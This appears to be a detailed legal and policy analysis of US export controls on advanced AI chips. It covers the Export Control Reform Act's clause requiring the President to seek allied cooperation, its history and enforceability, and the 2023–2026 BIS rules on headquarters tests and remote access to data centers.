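# Plurilateral Export Controls on AI Compute and the US Legal Duty to Seek Allied Cooperation

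## US export controls on AI chips and the kinds of international coordination

Export controls forbid people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without the government's permission. The United States has had such controls in peacetime since the 1940s, and since October 2022 it has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips away from China. The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a statute on "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

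American firms such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them and data centers worldwide run them. Much of what the United States wants to control therefore happens in other countries. In ECRA, Congress told the President to seek consistent controls from those countries' governments. The difficulty of getting them depends partly on the kind of control those governments would have to copy.

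### Licences, lists and end uses

An export licence is a government's permission to export particular goods to a particular buyer for a particular purpose. Most trade does not need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* explains how to find out whether a sale does. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. The exporter then checks the entry's reasons for control against a chart of countries, on which an X means that exporting the item to that country requires a licence.

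A licence requirement like this, which depends on the item and its destination, is a list-based control. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item or who the buyer is, and it can apply even where the chart shows no X. Allied countries usually call their nearest equivalent a catch-all control, because it lets the government require a licence even for unlisted goods.

List-based and end-use controls place very different burdens on the people who apply them. A customs officer can tell whether a list-based control applies from a data sheet and a shipping address. Under an end-use control, the exporter has to find out what the customer intends, and the control generally applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to know of the forbidden use. The customer can also change its plans after delivery.

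The line between end-use controls and controls based on items and destinations is partly a matter of drafting. Since 17 November 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first wrote this headquarters test as an end-use control. In January 2025 it moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into the part of the regulations that deals with items and destinations (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Exporters still had to establish who ultimately owned the customer.

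Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. BIS may review applications case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. It also publishes licence exceptions, which allow transactions that meet set conditions to proceed without an individual licence. A firm that ships without a required licence risks civil penalties and can lose its right to receive US exports.

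### How US rules follow a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose Nvidia's engineers in California design a chip and send the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chip and ships it to a data center in Malaysia. Sending the files is an ordinary export of technology from the United States. The finished chip is a harder case because it has never been in the United States.

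The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, gives several grounds for US jurisdiction. The regulations cover everything located in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content. They also cover certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. The chip from Taiwan falls under this last ground, known as the foreign direct product rule.

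The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains several versions of the foreign direct product rule, and its *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lays them out in a table by input, output and destination. The input condition concerns the technology, software or factory equipment used to make the product. It is enough that a major component of the plant is itself the direct product of specified US technology, and since leading chip factories all use American tools, an advanced chip nearly always meets this condition. The output condition concerns the product itself, and an AI chip meets it through its performance. The version for advanced computing applies to all destinations, a scope that BIS kept in its November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

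Other versions of the rule reach further down the chain of production. In 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling the Chinese company Huawei ordinary hard drives that appear on no control list. BIS had jurisdiction because Seagate's factory coated the disks with machines that were direct products of US technology, and because a version of the rule written with Huawei in mind sets almost no conditions on what the finished product is.

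Shipping the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport under US rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Not every item subject to the EAR needs a licence, but advanced chips going to Malaysia now do, because the November 2026 rule added Malaysia and four other countries to the destinations that require one. The rule has an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States. If the Malaysian operator later sells the chip to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

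The remaining ground, US content, is subject to a threshold known as the de minimis rule. If a manufacturer outside the United States puts $60,000 of controlled US parts in a machine worth $300,000, those parts make up 20 percent of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and Cuba, so on this ground the EAR covers the machine only if it is going to one of those few. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a US licence to go to the same destination on its own, so the machine's share of controlled US parts can also vary by destination.

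BIS has abolished the de minimis threshold for some goods. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China can come under US jurisdiction because they contain a single American chip. Under the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster read it, a seller who knows of a forbidden use in a data center also cannot rely on the threshold.

Reexport and transfer both require someone to hand over an item. A company in Shanghai that rents computing time on the chip in Malaysia receives no goods, and the chip never moves. In 2026, BIS addressed this practice, called remote access, by attaching a condition to the supply of the chips.

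### Total processing performance

The thresholds in these rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS adopted it in October 2023, when it replaced the original text of entry 3A090 with simpler paragraphs, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

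Nvidia's B200 makes a convenient example. Its published peak at 8 bits is 9,000 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the rating, and BIS counts only the rate without it. That leaves 4,500 trillion. Nvidia has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is 2,250, and

TPP = 2 × 2,250 × 8 = 36,000.

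At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the product is again 36,000. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot get under the limit just by quoting the chip's speed at another precision.

The main threshold that BIS set in 2023 was a TPP of 4,800, and the B200's TPP is seven and a half times that. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. The remote-access threshold of November 2026 is a combined 12,000,000 TPP, which a customer reaches with 334 B200s, or about 42 eight-chip servers.

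### How governments coordinate

No government has bound itself by treaty to coordinate its export controls with the United States. All the arrangements since 1949 have been informal, and each member carries them out through its own national law. Casey's Congressional Research Service report, *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), sorts these arrangements by how open they are and whether they have a standing institution.

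The four multilateral export control regimes cover nuclear technology; missiles; chemical and biological weapons; and, under the Wassenaar Arrangement, conventional arms and dual-use goods. In principle, any state that meets a regime's published conditions can join, but existing members must admit it by consensus. The regimes have technical working groups and annual plenary meetings, and all but the missile regime have more than 40 members. None formally targets a particular country. Chips would naturally fall under Wassenaar, of which Russia is a member.

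A standing plurilateral body has a closed membership. Its members choose one another because they share security interests, and they may set it up against a named adversary. The model is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Although CoCom was plurilateral in this sense, its full name was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Specialists began to reserve "multilateral" for open regimes only after the Cold War, so in older documents the word can mean either kind.

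Governments can also coordinate without an institution, through an ad hoc plurilateral deal for one purpose. In an early example from computing, the United States and Japan, and later Canada, ran a joint plan from 1984 to limit supercomputer exports beyond what CoCom required. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries committed to substantially similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. US talks with Japan and the Netherlands about chipmaking equipment for China were also ad hoc.

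### Why coordinate at all

Casey gives two reasons: coordination can make controls more effective, and it can make them cheaper for the country that imposes them.

Export controls are less effective when the target can buy the same product elsewhere, though they may still help by shrinking the supply and perhaps raising the price. Even when no one else makes the product, the United States may need other governments' help to stop unauthorised reexports. Reexports are probably the larger problem for AI chips. American firms are behind the leading designs, so most allies have few rival chips to withhold, but they do have ports, resellers and data centers within the jurisdiction of their own police and courts. For chipmaking equipment, foreign supply tends to be the larger problem, because Japanese and Dutch firms sell machines that a Chinese factory needs or could buy in place of American ones.

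The smaller the group of coordinating countries, the more it matters who outside it is willing to sell. Casey mentions this weakness of small groups only in a footnote.

Export controls can cost US firms sales that foreign suppliers then make, a problem known as backfilling. Buyers may also decide that American suppliers are unreliable and build their own industry. Satellites are the usual example. In 2007 the Defense Department found that strict US controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop competing space industries, though other analysts dispute that finding.

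It is plausible that unilateral controls cost more than shared ones, but the quantitative evidence is poor, and Casey says only that the claim is "commonly asserted". In 1987 a National Academies panel complained that nobody had produced a credible estimate of what national security controls cost, then commissioned a study, which found the cost substantial. Few studies have followed, and most of those cover single industries. When the Congressional Research Service surveyed the literature in 2000, estimates of direct losses ran from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of US GDP, a nearly thirtyfold range. Longer-run effects on innovation and market share were even more uncertain. These estimates also measure the cost of controls rather than the savings from coordinating them.

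### US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has changed its own rules often, which gives any government that wants to match them a moving target.

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP and adds the headquarters test.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and two more foreign direct product rules, in the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
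- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for the most advanced chips.
- **January 2025:** BIS gives chip factories and packaging firms new procedures for checking their customers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
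- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, in a final rule in the Federal Register (2026).
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies worldwide.
- **November 2026:** BIS requires a licence for chips going to data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

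## What the Export Control Reform Act requires the President to seek from other governments

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. A 29-word clause in section 4812 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, requires the President to try to get other governments to control exports much as the United States does. It is the third of seven things the President "shall" do when using ECRA's powers. How much effort the President must make, and for which controls, depends on a few words in the clause and on what ECRA repealed.

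### The wording of the duty

Section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations" in imposing control systems that are "consistent, to the extent possible," with US controls.

The duty falls on the President, who can delegate the work. Section 4813 gives the Commerce Secretary sixteen tasks to carry out on the President's behalf, from keeping control lists to seizing shipments, but negotiating with other governments is not among them. The previous statute, the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, made the Secretary of State responsible for negotiations over national security controls. Now that the general duty names no official below the President, Congress has a harder time asking a particular official why talks have not happened.

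The President must seek cooperation from other governments but has complied even if every ally refuses. The phrase "to the extent possible" comes directly after "consistent", so grammatically it relaxes how closely foreign controls must match, not the effort required of the President. A government lawyer might still argue that it qualifies the whole clause. Congress did not define "control systems", but the phrase is probably broader than "controls", since a system would plausibly include the licensing law, staff and penalties needed to put a list of restricted goods into effect.

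The President must ask other governments to match "the controls imposed under subsection (a)", meaning controls that the United States has already adopted. The wording therefore implies that the United States sets its rule before negotiating and that other governments will do the adjusting. In 1979, by contrast, Congress told the President to negotiate with CoCom's members for a shorter control list that every member would accept and could enforce. The 2018 clause contains no similar instruction. The benchmark also changes with US policy. When BIS eased its policy on sales of some chips to China in January 2026, it also lowered the level of control that the President must ask others to match.

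The clause covers "other governments" in general, not only allies, and "multilateral organizations" presumably means bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The members of a small closed group are also "other governments", so the President can meet the duty through plurilateral talks without going through a multilateral regime.

The duty applies "in exercising authority under this subchapter", so it is continuing, with no start date, deadline or end date.

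### End-use controls and remote access

The duty extends to any controls the President imposes under subsection (a), which has two parts. The first covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, by anyone, of items under US jurisdiction. The second covers US persons' activities anywhere in the world that relate to specific things, such as missiles, chemical weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Neither part mentions lists, and a rule against sending a chip to a certain kind of user restricts its transfer just as much as a rule against sending it to a certain country.

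Section 4813 supports the same conclusion. It requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of "foreign persons and end-uses" that threaten the United States, and to restrict transfers of controlled items to them. End-use controls are therefore an ordinary part of the Act, and the better reading is that the President must seek foreign counterparts to them as well as to the control lists.

The Act can arguably be read more narrowly. Congress tied the Secretary's list of persons and end uses to five purposes in section 4811(2)(A), which are to control items for use in weapons proliferation, destabilising arms build-ups, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. A Chinese company that wants to train a commercial chatbot does not obviously fall under any of them. If an end-use control aimed at such a company lay outside the Act, the President would have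 no duty to seek similar controls from other governments.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the company used forced labor and put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. The company argued that human rights are not among the five purposes. The court pointed to section 4813(a)(16), which lets the Secretary take "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the Act and that no law prohibits. Since Congress names protecting human rights as a purpose elsewhere in section 4811, the listing was probably lawful. By the same reasoning, BIS can base an end-use control on any purpose in section 4811, including preserving US military superiority.

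The duty to seek consistent foreign controls is harder to apply to remote access, because the customer receives no item. But the duty does apply to the November 2026 rule, because the rule restricts the supply of chips, which is an export, reexport or transfer of an item.

For American cloud companies, a direct ban on selling cloud time would fall under subsection (a) only where the service related to one of the named weapons or to a foreign military, security or intelligence service. For foreign cloud companies, it would do so only if an item changed hands. The President must therefore ask allies for measures consistent with the US condition on chip supply, but section 4812 does not require the President to ask them to regulate cloud services themselves. An ally might still choose to do so if its own law made that the easier way to get the same result.

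### The policy statements around it

Section 4811 of the U.S. Code is a statement of policy in eleven paragraphs, several of which concern other governments. Paragraph (4) goes well beyond the duty in section 4812. It commits the United States to "all the necessary steps to secure the adoption and consistent enforcement" of matching export controls by "the governments of such countries". The sentence mentions no countries earlier, but Congress presumably meant the members of the multilateral organisations it had just mentioned. Because the wording is unclear, a court would be wise not to rely on it heavily.

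Paragraphs (5) and (6) are milder. In paragraph (5), Congress declared that multilateral controls are "most effective" and that US controls "should" be coordinated with the regimes. In paragraph (6), it warned that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items "widely available from foreign sources", and said the United States should use unilateral controls only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. Congress plainly expected the United States to impose some controls alone. The warning about availability also applies less to leading AI chips, which have few foreign rivals.

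Paragraph (11), which could have the largest consequences, allows the President to use the Act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the first ten paragraphs. Read literally, it would make a chip rule lawful only if the rule served every one of those objectives, including the adoption of matching controls abroad. A President who never approached another government might then have no power to issue the rule. This is the best textual argument for a duty with real consequences, but the literal reading is probably too strict, because hardly any single control could also help NATO forces operate together, strengthen the defense industrial base and make the licensing system more transparent. Reading paragraph (11) as a requirement on the export control programme as a whole is more workable. In Changji Esquel's case, the D.C. Circuit found one purpose sufficient to support a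 listing and did not discuss paragraph (11) in its analysis of the statute.

Section 4813(a)(6) of the U.S. Code is about foreign availability, although Casey also cites it in connection with US participation in multilateral organisations. It requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a process for determining whether a foreign product is good and plentiful enough to make a US control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", which Congress did not specify. It could be talks with the supplier's government or a looser US control. Section 4813 also allows the Secretary to create exceptions to licence requirements, and BIS can use that power to reward governments that adopt matching controls.

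### The separate rule for emerging technologies

ECRA also has a specific instruction about other governments, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, section 4817. Several departments jointly identify new technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover, through a process that must include a public comment period. Commerce then controls the technologies, and the Secretary of State "shall propose" that the relevant multilateral regimes add them to their lists.

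Unlike the general duty, this one requires a concrete act from the Secretary of State, so anyone with access to the regimes' papers could check whether the Secretary had done it. If a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control.

The control does not lapse after three years, and "may" suggests that the agency head need not even conduct the review. The three-year provision came from a 2012 BIS procedure for controlling items that no existing entry covered. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, that procedure let BIS impose such a control so long as the government worked to make it multilateral within three years.

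The proposal duty also applies only to technologies that the departments identify through this process. If BIS issues a chip rule under the general powers in sections 4812 and 4813, the Secretary of State does not have to propose anything to a regime, and the three-year period does not begin.

### From the 1949 Act to the 2018 Act

Congress has passed four general peacetime statutes on exports of dual-use goods. The table also includes the 1985 amendments because they contained the strictest terms on allied cooperation.

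| Statute | Governments whose cooperation the US was to seek | What followed if foreign supply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | None mentioned | Nothing |
| 1969 | Defense treaty allies | The President had to tell Congress why security outweighed foreign availability |
| 1979 | All nations, with a uniform policy among treaty allies | The President had to negotiate to end the foreign supply |
| 1979 Act as amended in 1985 | The same | For foreign policy controls, Commerce might have to approve licences after six months |
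| 2018 (ECRA) | Other governments and multilateral organisations | Nothing specified |

Congress has lowered its stated goal over time. In 1969 it wanted "a unified trade control policy to be observed by" all treaty allies, as Casey quotes the Act. By 1979 it wanted only to "encourage observance" of a uniform policy, and in 2018 it sought only consistency to the extent possible.

The 1979 Act set more detailed requirements. For national security controls, the U.S. Congress told Commerce to require individual licences, as far as practicable, only when an international agreement already restricted the item, no other country had comparable capabilities, or the United States was seeking the agreement of other suppliers and needed a control in the meantime. The third condition would fairly describe October 2022, when the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China a few months before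 Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to similar restrictions. A President who kept a control on goods that foreigners also sold had to open negotiations to end that foreign supply.

Controls imposed for foreign policy reasons expired after a year unless the President renewed them. For these controls, the President also had to take "all feasible steps to initiate and conclude negotiations" with the governments of other suppliers. In its final form, which the U.S. Code (2017) preserves, the Act allowed a new foreign policy control only if the President determined that other countries' reactions were unlikely to make the control ineffective. Before imposing it, the President had to report to Congress on efforts to secure foreign cooperation.

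The 1985 amendments specified what Commerce had to do if negotiations failed. Suppose the United States restricted machine tool exports to a country on foreign policy grounds, but West Germany kept selling a comparable tool there. If negotiations did not bring West Germany in within six months, Commerce had to assess whether the German tool made the US control pointless. If it did, Commerce had to approve American firms' licence applications that met the other requirements for as long as the German supply lasted.

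In 2018 Congress repealed nearly all of this and replaced "all feasible steps" with "seek". Like the earlier Acts, the new Act does not make a control depend on allies' agreement. It also does not require talks before a rule is issued, a report on those talks, or an end to a unilateral control if they fail. Congress had used versions of these last three requirements before and left them out of the new Act, so it is hard to argue that section 4812(b)(3) implies them.

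The statutory wording on cooperation with other governments was firmest between 1985 and 2018, although Casey describes the directives as firmer with each successive Act. Casey may be right that ECRA refers to international coordination more often than any earlier export control statute.

In practice, Congress may have given up less than this comparison suggests. The old conditions had wide exceptions, and most of the conditions on foreign policy controls did not apply when the President was carrying out an international agreement. The old Act also expired for long periods. In 2001, for example, the President used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force.

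### Binding duty or exhortation

Section 4812(b)(3) can be read either as legally binding the President to make an effort or as expressing only a hope of Congress, in language no firmer than a policy statement.

The wording supports reading the clause as a binding duty. Congress put it under the heading "Requirements" and used "shall", whereas in section 4811 it used "should" for coordination with the regimes. When Congress wanted only to encourage something, it could use the standard phrase "sense of Congress", as it did for its hope that Commerce would generally decide licence applications within 30 days. Section 4815, on licensing, also refers back to "the requirements set forth in section 4812(b)".

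The argument that the cooperation clause urges the President to act but does not bind him rests mostly on the other items in the list. Congress also tells the President there to "maintain the leadership of the United States in science" and to strengthen the industrial base. Nobody could say on a given day whether the President had complied with either, and no court would order the President to keep the country ahead in engineering. If those items are goals phrased as commands, the cooperation clause may be one too. Presidents have also long resisted the idea that Congress can direct their diplomacy.

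The comparison with scientific leadership is imperfect, because US leadership in science depends on what other countries do, while the President alone decides whether to ask another government for cooperation. A President who imposed controls for years and never raised them with any other government would have broken the law as written. The clause is therefore binding, but it does not say how much effort the President must make, and a single formal request to a handful of governments would arguably be enough.

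It is also unclear whether the President must make the effort for each rule. The phrase "control systems" suggests a general effort to align whole systems, so talks with Japan and the Netherlands about chipmaking equipment might count even if nobody mentioned data centers. The phrase "the controls imposed" suggests that the President must make some attempt for every US control. On that reading, the President would have to raise the remote-access rule with other governments at some point, but could do so after it took effect.

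### Who could take the President to court

People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires agencies to take public comment on most new rules and lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from both the comment requirement and this court review, with exceptions for certain penalty cases. A chip company therefore cannot sue under the APA to strike down an export rule because the President never consulted allies. Even without the exemption, the APA would be a poor fit for this duty, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the statute.

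The exemption predates ECRA. According to the National Academies, the 1979 Act was the only major export control statute that shielded Commerce from APA review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and recommended repealing it. Congress instead carried it over into ECRA in 2018, but dropped a provision that had softened it. That provision, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, stated Congress's intention that the public should, where practicable, be able to comment on new export controls.

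Changji Esquel's case shows what remains. The D.C. Circuit held that a plaintiff can still bring an "ultra vires" claim, meaning a claim that the government has acted outside its legal powers altogether. The test has three parts:

- The statute rules out judicial review only by implication and not expressly.
- The plaintiff has no other procedure for raising the claim.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

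To win, a challenger must show that the government misread the statute so badly that a court could call the error "jurisdictional or nearly so". Quoting an earlier decision, the court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, which rarely succeeds. Judges also give the government extra deference on foreign affairs and national security, which makes the test harder to meet. Changji Esquel lost its request for a preliminary injunction.

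No court appears to have ruled on section 4812(b)(3), and a claim under it would be weaker than Changji Esquel's. The company could point to a decision that named it and to a provision that arguably limited the reasons for such decisions. A plaintiff relying on the cooperation clause would be challenging a failure to act, under a clause that commands diplomacy but prohibits nothing. The D.C. Circuit's opinion leaves room for claims that the government disregarded "a specific and unambiguous statutory directive", but "seek" and "to the extent possible" are far from specific. The failure would also be hard to prove, since most diplomatic requests are confidential.

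The plaintiff would also have to show that winning would remedy its injury, since federal courts generally refuse to hear cases where it would not. An exporter that has lost sales to China wants a court to strike down the chip rule. To get that, it would have to show that seeking cooperation is a condition of the power to control exports, and the best support for that is the literal reading of section 4811(11). Otherwise, the most a court could do is order the President to seek cooperation, which would not restore the lost sales.

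The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may give challengers only limited help. It ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that the decision is a particular concern for agencies like BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. But the Court based the decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to most of what BIS does under ECRA. The D.C. Circuit had also held that ultra vires review is more favourable to the government than Chevron deference was, and its extra deference on foreign affairs came from a separate line of cases.

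The other way to challenge a rule in court is through the exceptions to section 4821. A company that BIS fines for breaking a chip rule can obtain judicial review of the penalty, and it could argue in its defence that the rule was invalid because the President had not sought foreign cooperation. The company would have a real injury and would avoid the ultra vires test. It would still have to persuade the court that the rule's validity depends on whether the President sought that cooperation, and it would risk heavy penalties by testing the argument this way.

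### What Congress can check

Because the courts have little role, oversight falls to Congress. Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to send Congress a report by 31 December each year on how the government carried out the Act in the previous fiscal year. The report must cover nine topics, the third of which is how consistent other countries' export controls are with those of the United States. The main report must be unclassified, but Commerce can add a classified annex.

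This topic covers the goal of the cooperation clause but not the duty to seek cooperation. Commerce has to describe how closely foreign controls match U.S. controls, and it can do so without saying whether anyone asked for a closer match. The old law required more in the annual report. The U.S. Code (2015) required the President to justify any control stricter than the multilateral ones, estimate its cost to domestic industries, and give a detailed account of progress in certain required negotiations until they ended.

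The annual report is also slow. BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, which falls in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Commerce does not have to report on that year until 31 December 2027, more than thirteen months after the rule took effect.

Under section 4821(c), the President must give the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advance notice of any proposed change to the EAR and explain its purpose. The provision sets no minimum notice period, and the explanation need not cover talks with other governments. For emerging technologies, Commerce must report to eight committees at least every 180 days, and the reports must include the proposals to the multilateral regimes. This reporting requirement is the closest ECRA comes to making the executive branch account for its diplomatic efforts.

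Committees can still ask questions that the statute does not require anyone to answer in writing, and such pressure has worked before. In the early 1950s, members of Congress complained that NATO allies were not doing their share to restrict trade with the Soviet Union. In 1953, as Casey recounts, this criticism led the Eisenhower administration to reveal the existence of CoCom, until then a closely guarded secret, in a report to Congress. The report rejected both the view of some Americans that the allies were not cooperating and the view of some people abroad that the United States had forced its controls on them. It attributed the controls to voluntary agreement.

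Congress has also put pressure on allies directly. The Battle Act of 1951 declared a policy of refusing military, economic and financial aid to any country that did not embargo certain shipments to the Soviet bloc. ECRA contains no comparable threat. If Congress wanted more than a duty to "seek" cooperation, it would have to pass a new law, as supporters of the proposed MATCH Act want it to do for chipmaking equipment.

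## The US end-use controls that allies would be asked to match

If the United States asked an ally today to match its AI chip controls, the request would probably cover two end-use rules. One is the headquarters test, which since November 2023 has required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. The other is section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies. An ally would probably find section 744.24 harder to copy, because the company receiving the chips may have no Chinese owner.

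### The headquarters test

BIS originally put the headquarters test in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. The test covered the most powerful chips (entry 3A090.a), a weaker tier (3A090.b), and computers containing either. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved the test for the .a chips to section 742.6, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters began to ask whether the test still applied to those chips.

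On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS had never stopped enforcing it.

The test's strictness is affected by which section contains it. Requirements based on items and destinations, such as those in section 742.6, generally apply regardless of what the exporter knew, unlike the end-use controls in part 744. A seller who honestly missed a Chinese parent company could therefore still violate section 742.6.

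The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. If a Cayman Islands holding company owns a Thai cloud company, the exporter has to find out who owns the holding company. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) adds that exporters should do this before they ship.

The test presumably catches mostly Chinese companies, but Country Group D:5 includes many other countries. It had 22 members in January 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, including Iraq and Lebanon, with which many US allies trade normally. A government that copied the test word for word would also adopt the US list of arms embargoes.

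In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that "bona fide" data center operators could go on using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), takes this to include data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig saw as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

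### What section 744.24 restricts

The headquarters test applies to companies that acquire chips, so a Chinese company could avoid it by renting them. The aim of section 744.24 is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that an executive order told agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

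Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the requirement to data centers "wherever located" and to direct and indirect access. The control covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, according to Morrison Foerster.

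Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer knowledge when a seller ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids finding out. The rule applies to what the seller knew at the time of the transaction, so a server maker does not break it merely because its customer later takes on Chinese clients. BIS still expects sellers to investigate whether there is "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, which goes beyond checking where a parent company is headquartered.

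Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The number of chips needed to exceed this threshold depends on their generation. Perkins Coie equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 of the high-end chips of January 2025, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of 60,000, based on 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
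|---|---|---|
| High-end chip, January 2025 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 201 |

Three standard 72-chip racks of B300s are enough to reach the threshold. Leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold also covers customers using far fewer, and it will cover smaller clusters as chips improve. But TPP measures speed rather than use over time, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 330 B200s all year without anyone needing a licence under this section.

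BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Its description of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing power supplied to "companies". A cautious operator would count all such customers together.

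The control continues to apply after the chips are delivered. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies a year later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. This applies even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

A seller who knows of the forbidden use cannot rely on the de minimis threshold, so the control still applies to a US-origin chip inside a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

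No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The licence requirement therefore depends on what the customer runs on the chips, as well as on who the customer is and how much it rents. A data center operator may find it hard to check what a customer is running, since the same hardware can run a recommender system or train a language model.

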